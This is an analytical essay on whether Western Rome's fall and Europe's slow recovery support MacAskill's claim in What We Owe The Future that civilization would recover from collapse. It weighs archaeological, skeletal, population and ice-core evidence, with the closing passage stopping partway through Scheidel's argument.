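# The fall of Western Rome and Europe's recovery as evidence that civilization is resilient

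## What does MacAskill say about Rome, and what is it meant to show?

The Western Roman Empire, the western half of the Roman state, covered Italy, Gaul, Spain, Britain and the African coast as far as modern Libya. It was governed separately from the East for good after 395, when the emperor Theodosius I died and his two sons took one half each. The western emperors lost nearly all of this territory within eighty years. A Gothic army under Alaric sacked the city of Rome in 410. The Vandals took Carthage in 439, and with it some of the West's richest provinces. In 476 the general Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus, the last emperor in Italy, and ruled as king.

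"The fall of Rome" refers to the fall of the western half of the empire. The eastern half, which historians usually call the Byzantine Empire, lasted until the Ottomans captured Constantinople in 1453. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a blog series on Rome's decline, keeps mostly to the West because the East did not fall at any time near the fifth century.

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses these events in *What We Owe The Future* (2022) with a question about the future in mind. He is a longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to what happens in the distant future, and he starts from two claims: "Future people count. There could be a lot of them." The book's *End Notes* illustrate how many. If only a tenth of today's population lived at any one time, but humanity lasted a million years, roughly the span of a typical mammal species, there would be about 775 trillion years of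 human life, compared with about 3.7 trillion so far.

On that scale, it matters enormously whether a collapse would be permanent. MacAskill judges events partly by their "persistence", which in *What We Owe the Future* means how long a state of affairs lasts once something has brought it about. If industry vanished and came back after a thousand years, the gap would take up a thousandth of the million-year future. If it never came back, almost all of that future would be poorer, or would not happen. For this reason, Kurzgesagt's *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?*, a video made with MacAskill, calls a global collapse a possible "existential catastrophe". A longtermist could want more than the recovery of technology, though. Haydn Belfield, a writer on collapse and recovery whom MacAskill cites, thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate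 the recovered world.

MacAskill uses "collapse" to mean an event in which society loses the ability to make most industrial and post-industrial technology, according to a summary of the chapter by the video channel A Happier World. Scholars of past societies generally use the word differently. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined it as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, as Sabin Roman (2023) reports in *Theories and Models*. The Western Empire is a standard example of collapse in Tainter's sense, but it cannot be one in MacAskill's because it had no industrial technology to lose. Rome can therefore serve only as an analogy. Kurzgesagt draws that analogy openly, saying that Europeans forgot how to build indoor plumbing and make cement, and asking whether people today might lose their own technology in the same way.

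### The account and its sources

The printed book includes only some of MacAskill's notes, but the full set is online. The first 22 notes to chapter 6 cover Rome from the empire's height to the aftermath of its fall. Thirteen of them cite at least one of three books: Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), an archaeologist's case that living standards crashed; Ian Morris's *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), which scores societies numerically; and Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019), on why no later power rebuilt the empire and what Europe gained from that.

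MacAskill begins with the empire's size and wealth. In the notes to *What We Owe The Future*, he writes that it covered at least four million square kilometres, and probably more than five, while the European Union's land area today is just under four million. The empire traded over long distances, with some evidence of contact as far as Korea. About a tenth of its people had what Scheidel and Steven Friesen call middling incomes, between 2.4 and 10 times bare subsistence. The video lists central heating, concrete, double glazing and banking, and says the empire had about 30% of the world's population at its height.

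MacAskill describes the fall by quoting the Christian scholar Jerome, via Ward-Perkins, as saying that the whole world perished in one city. Jerome was writing in Bethlehem, in the half of the empire that survived, about the sack of Rome in 410. The western court was no longer in Rome by then, since the emperor Honorius had moved to Ravenna by 408 at the latest, as MacAskill records in his next note.

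Following Morris, MacAskill puts the city of Rome's population at about one million from AD 1 to 200, and he says it did not pass that level again until the 1930s. He also warns that ancient demography is "a very uncertain affair". A Happier World says the recovery took 1,400 years, which is right only if we count from the sixth century, after the city had emptied. Counting from AD 200, the last date MacAskill's note gives for the old peak, it took more than 1,700 years.

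Either way, this is the history of one city. Rome had grown so large because it was the capital of an empire that shipped grain to it, and its population could stay below a million long after the rest of Europe had become richer than any Roman province. The 1930s date shows how far the city fell, but it is very weak evidence of when Europe recovered.

On that later growth, MacAskill cites Scheidel, who argues that the empire's failure made European prosperity possible, and adds that the theory has many other proponents. This is a stronger claim than that Europe recovered, since it implies that the fall helped cause Europe's later success. In his note, MacAskill attributes the argument to Scheidel without endorsing or rejecting it, so it would be unfair to treat it as MacAskill's own view.

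### The figure of 336 years

Note 6.18, one of the notes on Rome, cites the wrong source. Its text is "The exact figure is 336 years", followed by a reference to a 2018 paper by Stanaway and colleagues. The bibliography of *What We Owe The Future* lists that paper as a study in *The Lancet* of 84 behavioural, environmental and other health risks in 195 countries between 1990 and 2017, so it can't support a figure for the length of a period in ancient history.

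The citation is a mistake, but the number has a real source, almost certainly Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Kemp compiled a list of ancient civilizations with their dates, and *The Lifespans of Ancient Civilizations*, a short blog post about the resulting graphic, gives their average lifespan as 336 years. MacAskill's bibliography also includes Kemp's 2019 article for BBC Future. Kurzgesagt rounds the figure, saying that virtually all civilizations end, after 340 years on average.

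Kemp counted as a civilization any society with agriculture, several cities, military dominance in its region and a continuous political structure, between 3000 BC and AD 600. That definition comes from P2P Foundation's *Duration of Civilizations*, which quotes Wikipedia. Because the political structure must be continuous, an entry on the list ends when a political order ends. China's Qin dynasty is among the shortest entries, yet when it fell, the Han dynasty took over much of its system of government, and people in China still knew how to cast iron. The article itself, BBC Future's *Are we on the road to civilisation collapse?* (2019), defines collapse more strictly, as a rapid and lasting loss of population, identity and socio-economic complexity.

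The average therefore supports the claim that states rarely last, but it isn't evidence of how often societies lose their technology or regain it. It also hides how a state's risk of ending changes with age. According to Washington State University, Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues found that this risk rises steeply for the first two centuries and then levels off, which lets a few states last far longer than the rest. One of these is Aksum, a kingdom in what is now Ethiopia and Eritrea, which Kemp lists as lasting about 1,100 years.

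Kemp, whose later book covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, told the Guardian's environment editor that he was pessimistic about the future (Carrington, 2025, *‘Self-termination is most likely’*).

### The argument, step by step

Two different claims run through all this, and they are easy to blur. The survival claim is that Rome's fall did not derail world civilization, because other societies carried on. The recovery claim is that the region that collapsed later regained its former level and passed it. Put together, with the missing link supplied, the argument goes like this:

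1. In the fifth century one of the largest and most technically advanced societies in the world lost its state, and its greatest city shrank to a fraction of its former size.
2. Other complex societies carried on regardless.
3. So even a very large regional collapse did not derail civilization as a whole (the survival claim).
4. Western Europe later regained what it had lost, and went on to industrialize (the recovery claim).
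5. What followed regional collapses is some guide to what would follow a global one.
6. So a global collapse, if one came, would probably not be permanent.

Kurzgesagt states the second and third steps almost in those words. It says that collapses have been regular but that none has "derailed the course of global civilization". Its examples are Aksum, the Eastern Roman Empire and Teotihuacan, a great city in central Mexico that had no contact with Rome. MacAskill's note 6.22, which probably supports the same claim in the book, cites National Geographic and five entries in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. That is thin sourcing, but the claim hardly needs more, since nobody disputes that these societies were standing in 476.

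The fourth step draws on Ward-Perkins for the severity of the fall, and on Morris and Scheidel for the long recovery afterwards. The fifth step takes the argument beyond history by generalizing from Europe to the world, and nothing in the Roman evidence establishes that generalization.

It helps to see where each claim would enter an estimate of the risk. The chance of a collapse from which humanity never recovers is the product of two others:

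P(unrecovered collapse) = P(global collapse) × P(no recovery, given a global collapse)

The survival claim bears on the first factor, because a global collapse is less likely if disasters tend to stay in one region. The recovery claim bears on the second. Either could be true without the other. If Western Europe had stayed poor and rural to this day, the survival claim would be unaffected, since Constantinople and Aksum would still have survived. If every complex society on Earth had fallen in the fifth century and later rebuilt, the survival claim would be false, but there would be much stronger evidence for the recovery claim than there is now.

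### Rome beside the Black Death and Hiroshima

MacAskill's two other main cases are the Black Death and the bombing of Hiroshima. The Black Death killed about a tenth of humanity and a third of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, according to Kurzgesagt. A Happier World puts the European share at between a quarter and a half. Europe's population recovered within two centuries, and the Industrial Revolution began two centuries after that. MacAskill notes that some economic historians think the plague sped up growth, since European wages more than doubled in the following century. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 killed about 140,000 people and destroyed or damaged some 90% of the city. Estimates of the city's population before the bombing range from 255,000 to 343,000. The population was 357,000 by 1955 and is about 1.2 million today.

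MacAskill says of the details he gives of Hiroshima's revival, "I have selected examples of strikingly speedy recovery". He adds that some of the services that came back within days ran in a limited form, and that others had never been inside the blast radius. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, suspects that the book as a whole cherry-picks its data because it has no social theory to constrain the choice, but on Hiroshima, at least, MacAskill tells readers that he was selective.

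The chapter's optimism depends on Rome less than the example's place at the front suggests. MacAskill has a separate argument about a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, which doesn't depend on what happened in the fifth century. It looks mostly at what the survivors would have to work with. There would be about 80 million of them, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC. In Kurzgesagt's version, many would know how to farm, since a billion people work in agriculture today, and much of the knowledge in the world's 2.6 million libraries would survive. Modern high-yield crops would still exist. The main worry is coal, because people may burn the easily reached deposits that a second industrial revolution would need.

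MacAskill thinks that danger remains after recovery. In another note, he gives an example of how one collapse should change people's estimate of the chance of another. Suppose they are 90% confident in a model in which the chance of collapse in a century is 1%, and 10% confident in one in which it is 40%. Overall, they put the chance of collapse at about 5%. If a collapse then happens, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, implies that they should be 82% confident in the more dangerous model and put the chance of a second collapse after recovery at about 33%. He says that more realistic starting assumptions would give a smaller increase, but a civilization that had collapsed and recovered would still have reason to think itself fragile.

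Rome differs from the companion cases in the kind of loss it involved. The plague killed huge numbers of people but left kingdoms, crafts and the Church in working order. Hiroshima was one city, and the rest of Japan could help rebuild it. The Bronze Age collapse of around 1200 BC would be a closer parallel, but A Happier World added it to its video and notes that it is not in the book. In the Roman West the state itself disappeared, and on Ward-Perkins's account many ordinary skills and comforts went with it. Rome is therefore the only one of the three cases in which Europeans had to rebuild a complex society after losing one, and its value as evidence of recovery depends on how much they had lost.

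## How badly did life in the West decline after Rome?

Historians disagree about how badly life declined, partly because they study different things. Edward Gibbon's *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, which began appearing in 1776, treated the end of the Western Roman Empire as a catastrophe, and few scholars objected for almost two centuries. Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) instead presented the late Roman and early medieval centuries as a creative age in religion, art and thought. In Brown's view, the Roman world changed a great deal but never came to a sudden end. In the 1990s the European Science Foundation funded a large research project along these lines, "The Transformation of the Roman World".

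In 2005 Bryan Ward-Perkins and Peter Heather both revived the argument that the West had fallen, and violently. Heather put much of the blame on the Huns. Their advance drove Goths, Vandals and others into the empire in groups too large for the western army to defeat, and as these groups seized land, the empire lost the tax revenue that supported the army. James O'Donnell, who sides with Brown, calls Brown's movement a reformation and the response to it a counter-reformation. Brown's view is still close to orthodoxy among medievalists, according to ACOUP, while most ancient historians now accept some version of decline.

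Much of the evidence for continuity is compatible with the evidence for decline. People in Gaul, Spain and Italy went on speaking Latin, which slowly became French, Spanish and Italian. The Church kept its bishops and gained power. In 506 the Visigothic king Alaric II issued a digest of Roman law for his Roman subjects. But a bishop could still have written good Latin and applied Roman law in a town where the aqueduct had run dry and people ate from wooden bowls.

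Violence is a separate question from poverty. Bret Devereaux, the historian who writes the blog ACOUP, agrees with Ward-Perkins that living standards crashed. But he thinks most Roman cities decayed rather than burned, and he blames the Romans' own civil wars for most of the damage.

### What archaeologists have found

Hardly anyone in the fifth century recorded living standards, so archaeologists infer them from measurable traces called proxies.

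Pottery is the most plentiful evidence of the decline. Potters at La Graufesenque in southern France made tableware that has been found in Scotland, Libya and Italy, and on the Atlantic coast of Portugal. Monte Testaccio, a hill in Rome, consists of roughly 53 million discarded jars, most of which had held olive oil. Ward-Perkins stresses that imported pottery reached ordinary households as well as rich ones. After the fall, people in most of the West had less pottery, and what they had came from nearer home.

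These finds are good evidence of mass production and cheap transport, but weaker evidence of when the decline came. La Graufesenque had lost its export trade by the middle of the second century, three hundred years before the last western emperor. The switch from clay jars to wooden barrels, which began in the second century, can also look like a loss of trade, because barrels rot on the seabed and divers find fewer traces of the ships that carried them. When the archaeologist Andrew Wilson counted only wrecks with stone cargoes, traffic held steady until about 400 and then dropped.

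Another problem is that fewer people leave fewer pots, even if each is as well off as before. Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019), in *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*, try to correct for this using a survey at Nettuno, on the coast south of Rome. They divide the trend in fine tableware and storage jars by the trend in estimated population, and conclude that people had more of these goods per head in the Roman period than before or after. The method is rough, since surveyors find and date most settlements by their pottery. This probably makes the decline in pottery per person look too small, because where people used little pottery, surveyors miss some settlements and underestimate the population.

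Romans often roofed even modest buildings with fired clay tiles, while early medieval builders relied more on wood and thatch. Expensive public building had nearly ceased by 450, apart from churches. In western Germany, dated timbers show a building boom in the early empire and a slump afterwards. Construction had picked up again by about 500, but to less than half its level in AD 100. The missing tiles show that the kilns, transport and customers that sustained the tile industry had gone, though a wooden house isn't necessarily a bad one.

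Small coins are better evidence of everyday trade than gold ones, because a gold coin could pay a tax bill but was little use for buying bread. New coins largely stopped reaching Britain after 402, whereas the Ostrogothic kings in Italy and the Vandal kings in Africa were still striking copper coins around 500. But old coins can circulate for decades, and people can trade on credit or in kind. A region without new coins had lost a convenient way to trade, but it may still have produced plenty of goods.

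Cattle grew larger under Rome and shrank afterwards. Ward-Perkins gives average heights of 115.5 cm for a cow in the pre-Roman Iron Age, 120 cm in the Roman period and 112 cm in the early Middle Ages. Devereaux infers that farmers who underfed such valuable animals were probably going hungry themselves. That is plausible, but farmers may also have bred large animals to plough for the market and stopped when the market disappeared. Jongman and colleagues say that Roman livestock carried perhaps double the meat. Ward-Perkins's averages imply a much smaller difference for cows. If an animal's proportions stay the same, its weight rises with the cube of its height, so a Roman cow would have been about 23% heavier than an early medieval one.

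Jongman has also counted animal bones from dated sites. In Italy they peak around AD 50, dip in the third century, recover in the fourth, and fall to almost nothing by 650, with the sharpest drop between 450 and 550. Walter Scheidel objected that people may have switched to fewer but larger animals. Jongman and colleagues answered that the counts for each species show no such switch. But these are total counts, so a smaller population would leave fewer bones even if nobody ate less meat.

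Evidence for everyday literacy is the weakest of the five types. People in Pompeii scratched shopping lists on walls, mostly for bread, which suggests that fairly humble townspeople could write and expected others to read. Low estimates of Roman literacy run from 10% to 30%, while estimates for the early Middle Ages usually go no higher than 20%. These ranges overlap, and scholars don't always mean the same thing by "literate". A volcanic eruption also preserved Pompeii's plaster, and no early medieval town in the West left anything comparable. Casual writing by ordinary people probably became rarer, but how much rarer is far less certain.

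### How far there was to fall

Brown replies that if western Europe was so poor in the sixth and seventh centuries, perhaps historians have exaggerated how rich it was before, and "there had never been a commercial unity to be destroyed". On this view, the Roman state kept goods moving by taxing farmers and feeding soldiers, and there was little trade outside that system.

That position was reasonable when scholars knew the Roman economy mainly from the writings of aristocrats who despised merchants, but it is harder to defend now. The wrecks and jars suggest a large sea trade in ordinary goods such as oil, much of it apparently outside state control.

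Devereaux explains how the Roman economy could grow without much new technology, and why it could then shrink so far. Farmers who can't rely on markets grow a bit of everything to guard against hunger. Under Rome, safe seas, a common currency and low barriers to trade let farmers specialize in what their land did best, such as olives in Baetica, in southern Spain. They could spend part of the proceeds on draft animals, manure and presses, which raised output further. When the empire broke up, farmers could no longer count on buying what they didn't grow, so they went back to growing a bit of everything and produced less. Devereaux sees no sign that farming technology declined.

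Part of the decline came before the fall. Most of the series peak in the first or second century, drop during the civil wars of the third, stabilize in the fourth at a lower but still high level, and then collapse in the fifth. Comparing Rome in AD 150 with the West in 550 therefore combines the third-century drop with the fifth-century collapse.

### Britain, Africa, Italy and Gaul

Chris Wickham's *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005), the standard comparison of regions, examines how long each region's state kept collecting taxes, how rich its landowners were, and how far its goods travelled. Landowners' wealth matters because their spending kept skilled potters and builders in work.

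Britain did worst by these measures. Roman rule had ended by about 410, no rich landowning class survived in the lowlands, and most goods no longer travelled far. Potters in Britain stopped using the wheel, which potters across the Channel still used. Ward-Perkins thinks Britain's economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans arrived.

Africa's decline came much later. The Vandal conquest ended the tax shipments of grain to Rome, but towns and potteries kept working, and shrinking quantities of African tableware still reached other Mediterranean ports well into the seventh century. Italy stayed fairly prosperous under its first Gothic kings. Its worst period began in 535, when the Eastern Roman Empire invaded to win it back, starting a war that lasted nearly twenty years.

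Roman control of northern Gaul weakened from the early fourth century, while the south changed more gradually, according to Quade and Gowland's *Height and Health in Roman and Post-Roman Gaul, a Life Course Approach*, which draws partly on Wickham. Yet the north later became the centre of Frankish power, and Wickham finds richer landowners and more active regional trade there than almost anywhere else in the post-Roman West.

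New evidence from Yorkshire suggests that metal production did not collapse everywhere in Britain when Roman rule ended. *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* (Loveluck, Millett and colleagues, 2025) reports the metal pollution in each layer of a sediment core from an old river channel 500 metres from a Roman town. Copper and zinc, which are released when lead ore is smelted, stayed high from the mid-fourth century into the sixth. Iron pollution rose steeply in the early to mid sixth century and then fell sharply, according to Krakowka's *Ore mining continued in post-Roman Aldborough*. The older evidence of collapse comes mainly from the south-east, according to Chemistry World, so the north may have had a different history.

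*Antiquity* announced the result under the headline "Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left" (2025), which is too much to conclude from one core. The dates before about 1100 have wide margins of error, because a radiocarbon date from the depth assigned to the early sixth century didn't fit the rest. People can also go on smelting iron in a region where nobody can buy good pottery. The core is good evidence against a complete and immediate collapse of industry in one mining district, but it does little to show that the economy of lowland Britain survived.

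### Did ordinary people gain?

Luke Kemp, whose list of civilizations probably supplied MacAskill's 336 years, thinks the usual story of collapse reflects the losses of the richest 1%. In *The rewards of ruin*, he argues that ordinary people often did better. Once the tax collectors had gone, farmers kept more of their grain and could eat more animal protein. People left crowded cities and caught fewer diseases. Where workers became scarce, they could demand better terms.

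The main evidence is height, since children who eat badly or are often ill grow less. Kemp says that Romans in Italy were 8 cm shorter than they might have been, and that skeletons across Europe became taller after the fall. The 8 cm is the gap between real Romans and a projection of earlier growth, so it depends on assuming that Italians would have kept getting taller for centuries. The claim about skeletons after the fall has better support. Jongman and colleagues collected measurements from more than 10,000 adults who lived between 500 BC and AD 750. Limb bones were shortest in the late first century AD, near the height of Roman power. They lengthened slowly from the second century and much faster from the fifth, in both sexes and in nearly every region except the East. This overturned the finding of Jongman's smaller 2007 study that thigh bones shortened dramatically in the fifth century.

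Results from single places are much less clear. *Heights across the last 2000 years in England* (Galofré-Vilà, Hinde and Guntupalli) began with 4,746 skeletons but could use the thigh bones of only 921 men. It also quotes larger samples assembled by Charlotte Roberts and Margaret Cox. *The diachronic trend of female and male stature in Milan* (Biehler-Gomez, del Bo and colleagues, 2023) uses measurements of 549 people, most of them poor. Quade and Gowland examined 844 skeletons from Gaul, but few had a thigh bone well enough preserved to measure.

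| Place | Men in the Roman period | Men after Rome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 168.6 cm (about 83 men, 270–410) | 170.3 cm (28 men, 500–600) | Galofré-Vilà and colleagues |
| England, larger samples | 169 cm (1,296 skeletons) | 172 cm (996 skeletons) | Roberts and Cox |
| Milan | 168.7 cm (65 men) | 168.0 cm (56 men) | Biehler-Gomez and colleagues |
| Southern Gaul, thigh bone only | 44.6 cm (14 men) | 44.6 cm (48 men) | Quade and Gowland |
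| Northern Gaul, thigh bone only | no sample | 46.4 cm (31 men) | Quade and Gowland |

The 28 sixth-century Englishmen all come from one cemetery in Kent, and the 1.8 cm rise in height is small enough to be chance. An earlier researcher used a different formula and put the men from that cemetery at 172.3 cm, so the choice of formula changes the estimate by as much as the measured change after Rome fell. In Gaul the only fair comparison is between southerners from each period, and the men's thigh bones didn't change. Other signs of childhood health moved in opposite directions. Defects in tooth enamel, which form when a child is ill or underfed, affected 22% of the Roman sample and 8% of the later southerners. Pitting in the eye sockets, which doctors associate with anaemia, became more common. The Roman sample also comes entirely from two towns, Arles and Saintes, so it may show the effects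 of town life more than those of Roman rule.

Two studies of other signs of health offer little support for Kemp's view. *Sex Differences in Frailty in Milan Over the Last 2000 Years* (Biehler‐Gomez, Marklein and colleagues, 2025) combines several bone lesions associated with early death into an index of frailty. Frailty rose slightly after the Roman period, though not significantly, and was highest in the late Middle Ages. *Bioarcheological Perspectives on the Timing of Adolescence in Rural Avar‐Age Austria* finds that Austrian teenagers of the seventh to ninth centuries went through most of puberty later than Roman teenagers from France and Italy, which usually points to a harder childhood.

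If Europeans did grow taller, they weren't necessarily richer. Jongman and colleagues find that diet and household goods were best when bones were shortest. They attribute this to disease, since Roman cities were large, dirty and well connected, and many houses had the toilet in the kitchen. As the population thinned out, infections spread less easily and children grew better, even while trade and production shrank. Diet could also have made people taller without economic growth. The Guardian's *Cows are key to 2,500 years of human progress* reports a study of almost 20,000 skeletons that links height to milk, and fewer people on the same land would have had more pasture each.

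The timing is also a problem for Kemp's argument. Bones began to get longer in the second century, about three hundred years before the western state disappeared, so its disappearance can't have started the trend, though it may have sped it up. The surviving skeletons may also be a biased sample. Many Romans cremated their dead until the first century AD, and richer families perhaps did so more often, which would leave too many poor people in the early samples. Jongman and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, but Devereaux takes it more seriously.

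Migration is another possible explanation, because height is largely inherited and some of the newcomers came from the north. *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce* (Blöcher, Vallini and colleagues, 2026) reports 258 newly sequenced ancient genomes, most of them from cemeteries along the old frontier in southern Germany. People of northern European ancestry were living there by the late fourth century, while Rome still ruled. From about 470 they married into families from the Roman provinces. Their descendants kept late Roman family customs, including lifelong monogamy and strict avoidance of marriage between relatives. This is good evidence for the kind of continuity Brown describes, in a region where the Roman state had collapsed.

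Further south, *Reconstructing the genetic ancestry of the archaeological site in Amiternum* reports a sharp genetic break in central Italy between the Roman and early medieval periods, but its Roman sample is one man. Geneticists can't yet say how much of the gain in height came from ancestry.

Kemp is probably right that the fall was less of a disaster for a farmer than for a senator, and that some survivors were healthier for it. But this leaves out the people who died. Devereaux thinks population fell largely because more mothers and infants died, while Kemp thinks many of the missing people moved to the countryside. Surveys of the western countryside outside Africa count against Kemp's explanation, because the number of rural sites also fell, often by half or more. Surveyors do miss wooden villages, but they would have to be missing a great many to account for a decline that large.

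### What MacAskill takes from Ward-Perkins

MacAskill takes a side in this dispute by relying on Ward-Perkins for the severity of the fall. His position implies that the Roman economy was rich and that the material decline after it was steep and reached ordinary households. The archaeology supports both claims, though much better for fifth-century Britain than for fifth-century Africa. His position doesn't imply a dark age in religion or law, or that people became shorter and sicker. Ward-Perkins's work also doesn't support the claim that society forgot most of what it knew, since outside Britain the West mainly lost trade and large-scale production.

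Taking this side makes the later recovery more impressive, but it is hard to reconcile with his use of Scheidel. As Jongman and colleagues note, Scheidel has questioned whether archaeological series like these are a good guide to Roman prosperity. If Scheidel is right, the West had less to lose, and its recovery is a weaker test of whether a society can rebuild.

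## How long did Europe take to recover, and did the fall help it?

How long Europe took to recover depends on the measure. Europe's population had returned to its Roman peak by about 1000, but the city of Rome's population did not return to its own peak until the 1930s.

The population figures below come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which the economist David Friedman cites in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Dark Ages*. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice* (Joseph McConnell and colleagues, 2018) traces European smelting year by year from 1100 BC to AD 800. *Social Development* (Morris, 2010) explains how Morris built his index, which scores societies on energy use, city size, war-making capacity and information technology.

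| Measure | Peak | Low point | Return to peak | Source | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe's population | 36 million, AD 200 | About 26 million, around 600 | About 1000 | McEvedy and Jones, partly via Slate Star Codex | Large: estimates for Roman Italy alone differ by a factor of two |
| City of Rome | About 1 million, AD 1–200 | Tens of thousands, from the mid-sixth century | 1930s | Morris and Italian census data, via What We Owe The Future | Large for antiquity, small for the return |
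| Largest city in western Europe | Rome, as above | Perhaps 50,000, leaving out Muslim Spain | London, 1801–1811 | Slate Star Codex for the low, British censuses for the return | Large for antiquity and the low, small for the return |
| Lead in Greenland ice | First and second centuries, until about 165 | Low for more than 500 years afterwards | Eighth century at the earliest | McConnell and colleagues | Dates are good to within a few years, but lead is an indirect measure of output |
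| Social development index | About 43 points, first century | About 28 points, around 700 | Early eighteenth century | Morris | A 10% error in the Roman score moves the return by about half a century |

### What distorts each measure

Population probably gives too early a date for the recovery. The *Atlas* counts the whole continent, including Scandinavia and the Slavic lands, which Rome never ruled. Growth there could have brought the total back to 36 million while many former Roman provinces still had fewer people than before. The starting figure is also uncertain. Augustus's census of 28 BC recorded about four million citizens, and historians disagree about whether that meant all citizens or only adult men. Italy had about six million people if it meant all citizens, and more than twelve million if it meant only adult men. A larger population also doesn't mean a richer one, since in a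 farming society more people usually meant less land for each.

The city of Rome's population is misleading in the other direction, because the city lived on imported grain. That grain came from North Africa and Egypt, as Turchin points out in *The Great Escape* (2020), and the state collected much of it as tax. Egypt's share went to Constantinople after the emperor Constantine founded his new capital there in 330, and the Vandal conquest later cut off Africa's. Rome's population therefore depended more on how much grain the state could supply than on the health of the economy.

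The largest-city measure has the same flaw, because its starting point is also Rome. Koyama's *The End of the Past* cites Rome's size in AD 100, larger than any European city in 1700, as a sign of the Roman economy's scale. But London, which had to buy its food, needed a far more productive economy than Rome's to reach the same size in 1801. The low point also depends on whether western Europe includes Muslim Spain, whose capital, Córdoba, had at least 100,000 people in the tenth century. Some estimates are several times higher.

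Lead reached Greenland because ancient smelters extracted silver from lead ore, and the wind carried the fumes north. Much of that silver became coins, so the lead in the ice reflects how much money the state minted as well as how much people produced. A fall in lead could also mean that miners had used up the easiest ore in Spain. In 2018, Christopher Loveluck and others published a study of an Alpine ice core in which lead rises again between about 640 and 670, just as north-western Europe switched from gold coins to silver. Mining did revive then, but most other measures were near their lowest.

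Energy use dominates Morris's index, although the index looks broader than the others because it scores four traits. Each trait can earn up to 250 points, the score of the world's leader in 2000. One trait is the size of the largest city. Tokyo led in 2000 with 26.7 million people, so one point represents about 107,000 residents. Rome, which the state fed, had a million residents, and they account for about 9 of the 43 points at the Roman peak, or about a fifth. Nearly all the rest comes from an estimate that people in the Roman core each used 31,000 kilocalories a day, counting fuel and animal feed as well as food. On energy alone, the West was back at the Roman level shortly before 1700.

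The larger problem is that Morris uses "the West" to mean all the societies descended from the first farmers of the Near East, not just western Europe, and he scores only their most developed part, or core. From about 250 BC to AD 250 that core included Italy. For the next eleven centuries it lay between modern Iraq, Egypt and Greece, and it moved to northern Italy and then towards the Atlantic only after 1400. The index has no score for Gaul or Britain in 700, when both were presumably well below 28 points.

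The date of return is more useful. By 1700 the core did lie in north-western Europe, and since Morris always scores the leading region, no other part of western Europe can have passed 43 points sooner. Koyama reports a similar date from the historian Aldo Schiavone, who thinks Europe's total wealth stayed close to ancient levels until the Spanish empire of Philip II, in the late sixteenth century, or even until mid-seventeenth-century Amsterdam. This is more a judgement than a measurement, but the sixteenth to early eighteenth centuries seem the best answer for the economy as a whole. Some regions had been rich long before then. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, cites estimates that Britain didn't exceed the income per head of fifteenth-century Italy until after 1800.

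### How much of the decline did the fall cause?

Europe's population began to shrink long before the Western Roman Empire ended. It had dropped from 36 million to about 30 million by 450, according to Friedman's reading of the *Atlas*. If the low point was 26 million, about three-fifths of the loss came before the last western emperor lost his throne. Lead pollution fell even earlier, when the Antonine Plague reached the empire in 165.

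The historian Kyle Harper bases an explanation on this timing in *The Fate of Rome* (2017). The empire grew during several centuries of warm, wet and stable weather, which raised harvests around the Mediterranean. The climate became less reliable from about 150. Roman roads, ships and crowded cities also helped epidemics spread, first the Antonine Plague, probably smallpox, and then another in the mid-third century. In the fourth century, drought on the steppe, the grassland that runs from Ukraine to Manchuria, may have pushed the Huns west. The coldest decades of the whole period followed volcanic eruptions in 536 and 540, and bubonic plague, known as the Justinianic Plague, broke out in Egypt in 541. Harper thinks it may have killed about half the people of the Eastern Roman Empire.

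Lee Mordechai and colleagues (2019), in *The Justinianic Plague: An inconsequential pandemic?*, dispute that toll. They reason that if half the population had died, other records should change abruptly in the 540s. They found no abrupt change in the numbers of dated papyri, inscriptions and coins, and pollen from lake beds showed no general decline in farming. This is good evidence against the claim that the highest estimates hold for every region, but much weaker evidence that the plague was minor. The dates of pollen layers can be wrong by decades, and a government that has lost many taxpayers may strike just as many coins. Peter Sarris, a historian of Byzantium, answered in *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* (2022) that the emperor Justinian issued emergency laws on wages and inheritance in the 540s and began minting underweight gold coins.

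Ancient DNA has settled part of the dispute by showing that the plague was widespread and deadly. Marcel Keller and colleagues (2019) recovered the plague bacterium from sixth-century graves in Germany, France and Spain, and from a village cemetery in Cambridgeshire that no surviving text connects with the plague. In 2025 Swamy Adapa and colleagues reported it from a mass grave at Jerash in Jordan, the first such evidence from the eastern Mediterranean, where the written accounts are richest. But DNA from a few dozen skeletons can't show what share of a population died.

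Karin Zonneveld and colleagues (2024), including Harper, reconstructed temperatures in southern Italy from microscopic fossils in the seabed and found that cold phases coincided with all three great epidemics. Hunger during these cold phases may have made people easier to infect, but three cases are limited evidence for that theory.

The Justinianic Plague began 65 years after 476, too late to explain the fall of the Western Roman Empire, but it may help explain why recovery took so long. If Harper is right, people in the West faced political collapse, a colder climate and repeated outbreaks of plague at once, so the centuries they needed are a poor guide to how long recovery from political collapse alone would take. If Mordechai and colleagues are right, the loss of the state must explain more of the slump. Harper's account gives more support to MacAskill's optimism, because it implies that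 Europe recovered from something worse than the end of a government.

### Scheidel's case that the fall helped

Walter Scheidel, whom MacAskill cites on Europe's later growth, asks why nobody rebuilt the Roman empire. He isn't much interested in why it fell, since every empire of its kind eventually did. In *Escape from Rome*, he estimates that Rome ruled more than 80% of Europe's people and that no later power ruled more than about 20%. In China, by contrast, the Han empire broke up in the third century, but the Sui dynasty reunited the country in the sixth, and later dynasties kept restoring the empire.

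He examines seven occasions when someone might have done the same in Europe, from the Eastern Roman Empire's invasion of Italy in the 530s to the Napoleonic Wars. For each, he asks whether a small, plausible change to events would have produced a lasting empire, and concludes that it would not.

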